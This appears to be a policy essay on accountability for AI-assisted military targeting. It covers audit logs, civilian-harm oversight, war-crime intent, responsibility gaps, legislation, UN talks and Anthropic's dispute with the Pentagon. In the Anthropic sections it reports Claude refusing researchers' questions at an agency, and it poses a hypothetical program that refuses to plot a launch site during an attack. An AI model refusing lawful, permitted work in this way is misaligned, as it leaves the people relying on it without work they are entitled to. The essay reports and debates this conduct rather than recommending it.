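Neither record settles whether the man was a fighter, so the investigator has to talk to the farmers whose pumps he repaired. But with the full record, she can compare the three visits on the major's screen with everything the database held that evening, and she will find the forty visits to other fields. Her inquiry then moves from the major to whoever decided what the screen would show. With the one-line record, it probably stops at the major, because no one else is named in it.

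A full record can also mislead. The file may have stayed open for six minutes because the major was on the telephone. She may have copied her reasons from the software, or written them to protect herself. An auditor can detect such habits only by comparing many records, for example by finding the same sentence in two hundred approvals. The army would also have to log refusals, because an auditor can't calculate how often an officer refuses from her approvals alone.

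Officers might object that there is no time for this in a war. But software can fill in most of the page, so they would only have to write their doubts and reasons. If that took three minutes per strike, the roughly 300 strikes a day of the 2026 Iran campaign would require 15 hours of work a day, spread across a large staff. Writing up all 5,000 potential targets that Maven can reportedly process would take 250 hours, so an army would have to rely mostly on automatic logs for those. A more serious objection is that officers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect lawyers to read them.

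On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body with one chair from each party, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, addressed the approval button, and Joe Chapa, who researches applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, addressed auditing. The button's design limits what an audit can find, because pressing it leaves a one-line record unless the designers make the software store more, and an auditor cannot recover information that the software did not store.

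Perry World House therefore wants designers to make systems auditable from the start, and armies to keep them auditable at every stage from developing a target to assessing the strike. The early stages matter because, as Dorsey and Bo argue, software that identifies and nominates targets may constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. A log that begins at the final approval would miss those early stages. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds that operators, commanders and legal advisers should document their decisions in a form that supports independent review, because an army with the only copy of the records controls who reads them.

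### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had started to build a common store for one part of this information, reports of civilian harm. In August 2022 it adopted an action plan on civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. The plan included a data platform on which every command would record these reports in the same format. On 13 May 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reported that the department had made real progress on the plan by February 2025 but had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline.

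In February 2025 two senior officials separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to set up. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department had stopped the work anyway. The Army ended funding for the data platform, the steering committee did not meet after December 2024, and many of the specialists left or took other posts. Wes Bryant, who used to run the center's harm assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that what remains is "a shell on paper". Current and former staff told ProPublica (*Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth "Defunded and Impeded" Efforts*) that the programme had shrunk by about 90% by the time of the Minab strike.

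The main text of the review describes the platform as on track for initial use on 1 October 2025, but an appendix records that it was still unusable when staff tested it. It would have stored information about harm rather than approvals. Its loss still matters for understanding how AI affects civilians. If analysts could link standard harm reports to logs of which strikes Maven had assisted, they could make the comparison that Airwars could not make for Somalia.

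The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how confident an officer with engagement authority must be before treating a target as positively identified. Two commands could therefore record a target as "positively identified" on very different evidence. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only for common terminology in its doctrine. The review also cites a 2021 inspection, which found that Central Command's subordinate units had followed targeting procedures, but that gaps in their casualty paperwork left the command unable to show they had followed its policy.

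The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. In a separate analysis, Just Security says the Pentagon is violating the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had responded to a draft of the review in December 2025. He wrote that the department had appointed the official the law requires and that the center still had full-time staff, and he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm. The inspector general lists both of its recommendations as unresolved.

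Some work has continued. In July, The Intercept (2026) described a later report on the center, which had developed an AI assistant to help staff analyse where civilians are. The assistant reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that software could help protect civilians as well as find targets.

### What knowledge or intent a war crime requires

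Even a complete record may not lead to a conviction. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor must prove both intent to attack and knowledge that the person attacked was a civilian. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked that knowledge. The major believed that the man belonged to a rocket crew. If that belief was honest, she did not intend to attack a civilian, even if she formed it carelessly.

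The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in the *Galić* case. It held that recklessness was enough, though negligence was not, and that prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. Under that test, it matters what the person approving a strike knew about the software's record. A major who knows that the model performed well in recent trials has a reasonable basis for believing that the target is a combatant, but one who has read that it confuses farmers with rocket crews and approves the strike without looking further may be reckless. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If the person who approved that strike saw such a warning, it is much harder to call the strike an honest mistake.

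An officer who approves a long list of targets can honestly think that each man is probably a fighter and still be practically certain that she is ordering the deaths of some civilians, even though she can't identify them. Suppose she approves 100 names from a list that she knows to be 90% accurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are fighters is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Prosecutors normally have to prove what an accused person believed about a particular attack, and her doubt about each was only 10%. A court that treated the whole list as a single attack might see it differently, but I know of no settled rule.

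An attack that kills bystanders is a separate crime only if the attacker knows that the harm will be clearly excessive. If the software's estimate was zero civilian deaths and the major believed it, she lacked that knowledge.

The strike on the Kunduz hospital shows how this works without AI. The gunship's sensors pointed at an open field, so the crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. Investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, but nobody was criminally charged. General Joseph Votel explained that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

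An American officer who approves a strike carelessly can face a court-martial for dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, neither of which requires intent to kill a civilian. But the armed forces decide whether to charge their own members. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, though it claims jurisdiction over acts in Gaza because Palestine has joined.

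Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that AI removes the basis of criminal responsibility, because an officer who cannot inspect the software's reasoning cannot state the factual basis for her belief. This seems too strong. The major cannot explain how the model arrived at 0.94, but she can name the three visits and the tubes, and an investigator can ask whether those were good enough reasons. The argument applies to an approver who saw only a name and a score.

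### The commander, the builders and the state

Lyngaas reports that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to make them. A commander can be guilty of a war crime by ordering it, for instance by telling analysts to approve every target that scores above a threshold when he knows the score is nearly worthless. He can also be guilty through command responsibility if his subordinates commit crimes, he knew or should have known of them, and he failed to prevent or punish them.

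Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the major made an honest mistake, there was no crime, and software cannot commit one. A commander who heard for months that approvers had 20 seconds per name and did nothing may therefore not be liable under the doctrine, even though it was designed for commanders who ignore what their subordinates are doing.

Some scholars want to change the rules on responsibility. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) sets responsibility aside but lists several proposals, including one by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias that would make commanders subject to a form of liability for what autonomous cyber weapons do.

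The staff who configured the system are harder to hold responsible. They set the threshold at 0.90 and decided that the major's screen would show only visits to launch fields. Those choices contributed more to the pump repairer's death than anything the sergeant did. But the staff did not know he existed, and they may have made the choices before the war began. Unless they knew that the system would lead to attacks on civilians, a prosecutor would struggle to show that they took part in a crime. They could still lose their jobs or face discipline for careless work, provided that a record shows who chose the settings.

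A supplier has further defences. The International Criminal Court tries only people, not companies. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how a court would apply this to software that learns from data, since nobody specifies its behaviour precisely. A company can also argue that the army changed the product's purpose. Perry World House notes that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting.

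More than one supplier may be involved in a strike. Just Security describes a sworn declaration of June 2026 in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to workflows in Palantir's Maven. According to the declaration, those workflows helped forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. An investigator would need to know what each company's model had contributed to a particular target, so a log entry that listed only "Maven" would not be enough.

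The state is the easiest party to identify. Under Additional Protocol I and older treaty law, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. According to Inside Story, state responsibility probably doesn't differ between a soldier's conduct and the output of technology the state used. Holding the state responsible doesn't require proof of a state of mind, and the state can't use its software's unexpected behavior as a defense.

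But there must still be a violation. If everybody took feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the army may have broken no rule, in which case the brother has no legal claim. American commanders can make voluntary payments to victims' families without admitting fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for unlawful harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no individual was to blame. If that system also covered strikes that software only proposed, the reason for the error would matter less to the family, though it would still matter to anyone trying to prevent another.

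### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose makers cannot predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom we could fairly hold responsible.

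Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the system could make such mistakes, and the more it learns for itself, the less its conduct reflects what they did. The commander sent it out, but if it really chooses its own targets, he did not choose these. The machine did choose them, but nobody can punish it because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe even our enemies that much respect. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

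An approver seems to close the responsibility gap, since the major accepted this target. But blaming her would be unfair if she had 20 seconds and a misleading screen. Sparrow asks whether each candidate for blame controlled the machine's choice, but people can also be to blame for running a system at a speed or error rate they knew to be dangerous, and somebody gave the major only 20 seconds. A gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care. Armies without AI also kill people through honest mistakes for which nobody deserves blame, and few conclude that they may never fight.

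Simpson and Müller ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and deny that responsibility is the crucial question. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance, and if it fails within that tolerance, there may be nobody to blame, although the people who set the tolerance had to justify it. On this view, the pump repairer's family should ask whether the software exposed him to more risk than an ordinary staff would have. That question is sensible, but an army can answer it only if it keeps records of its errors.

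The farmhouse case also differs from Sparrow's because several people each did something slightly wrong. A designer left out the other visits, an analyst did not look for them, and the major spent 15 seconds on the visits she had. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. There is plenty of responsibility in such a case, but each person's share may look too small to justify punishment, and nobody can tell how large each share was without a good record.

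### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which one person takes all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can be blamed for events the operator had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

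One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Much of the early criticism fell on them, although the panel had given them the wrong impression. The major is in a similar position. She is the last person involved in the decision, her name is the one in the record, and official statements that a human decides direct attention to her.

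An experiment with hypothetical car accidents supports Elish's concern. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blamed an automated system less than a human driver when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes.

One reply is that the nearest human sometimes deserves the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case partly fits Elish's account, because the car had failed to classify Herzberg correctly and Uber had disabled its emergency braking. But investigators also found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. An approver who never opens the file on a proposed target neglects their job in much the same way.

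The military record suggests another reply, that armies often blame nobody. None of the assessments the *New York Times* obtained included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The inquiry into the deaths of Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in Somalia found no one at fault. After an American drone killed ten civilians, including seven children, in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished no one. An approver in an institution that protects its officers may have less to fear than a safety driver.

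In these cases officials can say that the software is not to blame because a person made the decision, and that her reliance on the software shows she made an honest mistake. Both statements may be true, and the victim's family is left with no one to hold responsible.

Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations modelled on those for civil aviation. Aviation investigators try to prevent the next accident and leave blame to the courts, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to admit errors. Separating investigation from blame in the same way might persuade an officer to write down her doubts. The drawback is that a family may learn exactly how a relative died and still see no one punished.

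### The freedom to refuse a lawful strike

A human approver can catch errors and answer for them, but Shany and Shereshevsky give another reason to want one. People can hold back from force that the law allows but does not require, and they argue that this freedom is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. An autonomous weapon that followed every rule perfectly could still be objectionable, because it would systematically use as much force as the law authorises.

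George Orwell described having a chance to shoot an enemy soldier during the Spanish Civil War. The soldier was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire because he now saw a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

Shany and Shereshevsky are defending a choice about the particular man in the trench. A critic could answer that engineers can program restraint, for example by telling a weapon to spare anyone who is half dressed or to attack only when the military gain is large. This would save lives, and the people spared would not mind that a program had done it. But it would be a policy made in advance by people who had never seen the man.

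Mercy can also harm other people. The soldier Orwell spared could have killed someone the next day, and the town under rocket fire might reasonably object if the major let a real crew member go because she felt sorry for him. Officers may also find it easier to pity people who resemble them. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason to let people refuse than as a claim that they refuse in the right cases.

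Shany and Shereshevsky also ask how far their argument applies to decision-support systems. On paper, the major is still free to refuse any proposal. The drone crew has much less freedom, because soldiers usually may not refuse lawful orders, so most of the army's power to hold back from lawful strikes rests with her. She can use it only if she has time to think about the man as a person as well as a target, and if her superiors accept "lawful, but not worth it" as a reason. If they judge her by the number of targets she approves in a shift, every such refusal will count against her.

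## Who may limit the use of AI in choosing targets?

An approver's superiors decide how long she has to review each target file and whether she may refuse a lawful strike. They rely on software that a company sold to the army on agreed terms, and they work under laws that a legislature can change. In 2026 one supplier insisted on its own limits, and the American government replied that a company had no right to set them.

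### Anthropic's contract

Anthropic makes Claude, the language model that helped sift data for the strikes on Iran. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan site's account of the later litigation, lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses the contract permitted. The company would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

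In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the term, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th. The two sides had already argued over whether the contract ruled out Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court file identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

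In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts the measures President Trump and Hegseth took against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove the products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

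| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Exclusion in force, petition for rehearing pending |

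Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the designation rested on "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

The Washington case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody manipulates a technology so that it no longer works as the government needs. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic does this deliberately when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its "noble intentions" make no difference. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic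 had said a possible operation would break its terms.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, taking the view that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a supply chain risk.

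On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. The court does not appear to have decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

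Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development. That complaint is inconsistent with RedState's list of permitted uses, unless he meant the company's ordinary commercial terms.

### Elected officials and suppliers

The government has a good argument about who should answer for a war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question his defense secretary, but citizens have no such control over a company's managers. If suppliers could attach conditions to their products, the way a country fights would depend on which companies made the best software and what their managers believed. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier let the army use its model only against countries its owner disliked. Michael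 wrote after the September ruling that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

Commanders also need to know what their tools will do. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. Suppose the major's program refuses to plot a launch site during a rocket attack because it was trained to treat the request as forbidden. The town would then be in danger because of a decision that no official had made.

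The company can reply that refusing to take part in something is different from commanding it. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of several drugs so that prisons could not use them in executions. Pfizer was not seen as claiming a judge's authority over sentences, and the states kept their power to execute people, though they had to find other means. Anthropic's refusal likewise left the Pentagon free to build autonomous weapons with someone else's model. Benbaji gives a veto to those who supply a war's resources and run its risks, but a well-paid contractor runs few of the risks, so its right to refuse has to come from its freedom to choose its work. A state can sometimes override that freedom. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president require companies to prioritise defence orders, though it is doubtful whether this extends to retraining a model.

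Anthropic also argues that its models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. A maker often knows a product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so the Pentagon has a reason to listen and the company has a reason not to sell. But expertise does not give the company the right to give orders, as the case of the magistrate and Joe showed. The argument also worked against the company in court. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that this was enough reason for the Pentagon to treat it as a risk.

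Both sides can be largely right, since a government may reject a contract whose terms it dislikes and buy elsewhere, and a company may decline work it thinks wrong or unsafe. Neither principle justifies stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian business. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the California injunction still blocks the broader designation and its accompanying measures. The September ruling could still affect other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the 2018 law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its aims.

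"All lawful uses" is a looser limit than it sounds, because American law sets no explicit bounds on where commanders may use AI in targeting, and the Pentagon itself writes the directive that comes closest to setting any. A company's limits are not very secure either. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, and in November it sold shares to the public, so its managers now answer to investors who may want military contracts.

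### Villar on the human in the loop

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the strike on the farmhouse, because an officer approved it. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar grants that a ban on unsupervised weapons may be ethically valuable, but objects that it treats the mere presence of a person who authorises the strike as the central safeguard. She distinguishes control, which includes being able to intervene in time, from judgment, which means working out whether a particular target is lawful in its circumstances. An officer can have complete control over a launch and still be unable to judge whether the target is lawful.

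Villar argues that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems weaken judgment in different ways. With an autonomous weapon, people set the criteria beforehand and cannot foresee what the weapon will encounter. Decision-support software selects which features count as relevant, correlates them and gives the officer a finished profile, so she never examines the context that gives the data its meaning. One of Villar's examples is a civilian who joins the fighting. He loses his legal protection only while he takes part, so an officer has to know what he is doing at the time, which she could not learn from a profile based on last month's phone calls.

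Villar does not object to software that displays information and leaves people to assess it. That exception is hard to apply. The major's screen showed only real visits, but it misled her because of what it left out. Somebody has to choose what a display includes, even if the software never suggests a target.

She also goes too far in concluding that people who approve machine profiles cannot make the assessment the law requires. A Ukrainian pilot with live video of a tank often can, and a recent photograph might have saved the school in Minab. Her argument works better as a demand to know what the approver sees. In fairness to Anthropic, the company did not vouch for every other use of its product by refusing one.

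Villar believes that armies rely on human approval partly to make AI targeting systems acceptable to the public, which expects soldiers to take care not to harm civilians. She gives no direct evidence of that motive, and the quantity of data is an obvious reason to use the software. Whatever the motive, people who hear that a human approves every strike may assume that this person examines each one carefully.

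### What legislatures have done

Congress has a stronger claim to set limits than the Pentagon's suppliers and, on most matters, than the Pentagon itself, because the American constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Presidents reply that they direct operations as commander-in-chief, so a law that picked individual targets would probably fail. A law about how officers must check targets is much closer to ordinary military regulation.

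So far Congress has mostly asked for information. A December 2024 defence act requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Another, from December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed firmer limits in March 2026. Her AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would turn Anthropic's two limits into law, and Villar's criticism would also apply to it.

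The bills by Kelly, Gillibrand and Schiff deal mainly with records and accountability. The House's plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software bears most directly on the major's target list. But the Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it. Congress faced the same problem with interrogation. In 2015 it restricted interrogators to the methods in a published Army manual and required the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. Lawmakers could attach the same condition to the directive. None of the 2026 proposals appears to have become law by late November.

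The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive law on AI, exempts systems used only for military purposes. European armies therefore get their rules on targets proposed by AI mainly from their own defence ministries.

### The United Nations and the Red Cross

Governments worry that an enemy will ignore any limit they adopt alone, so they have a reason to seek a treaty. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), at least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, and Russia and Israel also opposed a binding agreement.

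Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations, but it ended on 21 November with a much weaker decision. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* presents the result as an agreement, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which follows the *Guardian*, calls it a collapse. The result is best described as a postponement, because the talks continue and nobody has conceded anything.

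States that want rules sooner could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997, though the main military powers would probably stay out. KCLU notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile, so a treaty can influence states outside it. But states can also abandon a limit when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

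Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the farmhouse strike. Villar quotes a definition from the UN talks that applies to systems that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A system that needs an officer to approve the target falls outside that definition.

The UN General Assembly has addressed military AI more broadly, but its resolutions do not bind states. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, and it led the secretary-general to collect states' views. A year later the Assembly arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026, where delegates can consider decision support as well as weapons.

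The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts others by type of target, place and duration. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026), told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*). Her statement is broad enough to cover a program that only proposes targets.

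The Red Cross has recommended that decision-support software help people decide and not replace them. Two of its advisers, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, wrote in 2023 that a faster tempo adds to the danger for civilians. They recommended what soldiers call tactical patience, which means slowing down to give an officer time to gather information and consider alternatives. In the farmhouse case, another hour of watching might have shown that the man was laying pipe in a field. But this is only advice, and a commander who believes that speed saves his own soldiers can disregard it.

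### What people in nine countries would accept

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report an online survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for them in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

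| Machine's role | No lethal force | Lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

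Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The autonomous weapon had the least support in all nine countries, but otherwise people seemed to distinguish little between the uses. Those who believed that AI benefits society were the most likely to support military AI, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions affected support mainly for the autonomous weapon. Against the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they think it would be too risky for their country to go without it.

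These results suggest that many people would accept machine proposals if a person makes the decision. But the item on air strikes doesn't specify how long the approver has to decide, how often the software is wrong or how many civilian deaths an officer may accept. The phrase "enemy units" in the item on autonomous weapons implies that the machine has found the right people. Ipsos finished its interviews before the strike on the school in Minab and the government's action against Anthropic, either of which could have changed opinions. Jungherr and colleagues point out that the sample leaves out Ukraine, Israel and Russia.

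Researchers could better test whether people consent to current practice by describing the same target list to two groups, telling one that an officer spends half an hour checking each name and the other that she spends 20 seconds. If the second group were much less willing to accept the list, a government could not count general support for human approval as support for quick checks.

### Can people authorize what they are not told?

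Citizens can authorize a war without knowing the targets, just as a patient can agree to an operation without hearing about every stitch. Aquinas also allowed commanders to hide their plans. But the patient's consent does not cover a surgeon's private decision to let an untested machine choose where to cut, and a general method of deciding whom to kill is closer to that decision than to a stitch. If people accept the method because officials say humans make the decisions, and they take that to mean careful review, their consent rests on a belief that may be false.

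Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that a democracy may keep secrets as long as its citizens can openly debate which kinds of secret to keep. An army has good reason to hide that its AI system gives a higher score to men who often change phones, because fighters who knew this would stop changing them. An enemy would gain much less from knowing what share of proposals officers reject, or how many false targets they catch when the army plants some as a test. The minimum time for each review is more sensitive because it might reveal how fast the army can strike, but the army could publish it after a campaign. Publishing a bad error rate would embarrass the army and help enemy propaganda, but so do most reports of military failure that democracies publish.

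Even if people would agree to a secret practice if they knew the details, a government cannot claim their consent, just as someone who takes a neighbour's car cannot claim permission because the neighbour would have lent it. How much the lack of consent matters depends on where a state's authority comes from. On Lazar's account, the community's authorization adds to the case for fighting, and people have not clearly authorized a practice they do not know about. On the rival account, a state has authority because it governs lawfully and competently, so a secret practice could still be authorized if a lawful institution approved it and supervises it.

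That second answer relies on elected representatives, who can receive secret briefings on the public's behalf, as they do about intelligence agencies. This works only if representatives learn what the army is doing. After the strike on Minab, House Democrats had to ask by letter whether a human had verified the target, and Americans voted in the congressional elections of 3 November without seeing the Pentagon's investigation.

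## Where does the comparison with traditional tests of authority break down?

Rulers have always left most of the killing to officers, and those officers have usually chosen their targets based on what other people told them. An officer who approves strikes in secret may therefore have more in common with a ruler who declares war openly than it seems. If relying on others never affected their authority, relying on AI may not affect it either.

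### The case that nothing has changed

Modern military staffs follow a model about 200 years old. Staff officers gather information, identify possible targets and write the files, and commanders approve plans they cannot personally check. For example, a general who ordered the bombing of a factory in 1944 had not visited it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that armies used intelligence to find and kill particular enemies before AI, and that AI only made the practice more dependent on data.

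The law accepts that commanders rely on others. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, names three decisions for which commanders need intelligence: whether a target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and which precautions to take. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Article 57, people who order long-range attacks cannot have personal knowledge of the target, but they remain responsible and must ask for more information if they have even a slight doubt. That duty is the same whether a lieutenant or a program supplied the information.

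Human staffs have also made the mistakes that critics now blame on software. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its staff had misidentified the headquarters' location, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The record on the school in Minab was similarly out of date. The embassy bombing discredited the CIA's methods, but it did not show that NATO's commanders lacked authority to order attacks.

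Nearly all commanders have relied on advice they did not check, and they still had authority. The major therefore does not lose her engagement authority just because a program gave her the name instead of a lieutenant, although the lieutenant did more than supply names.

### What a staff officer can do

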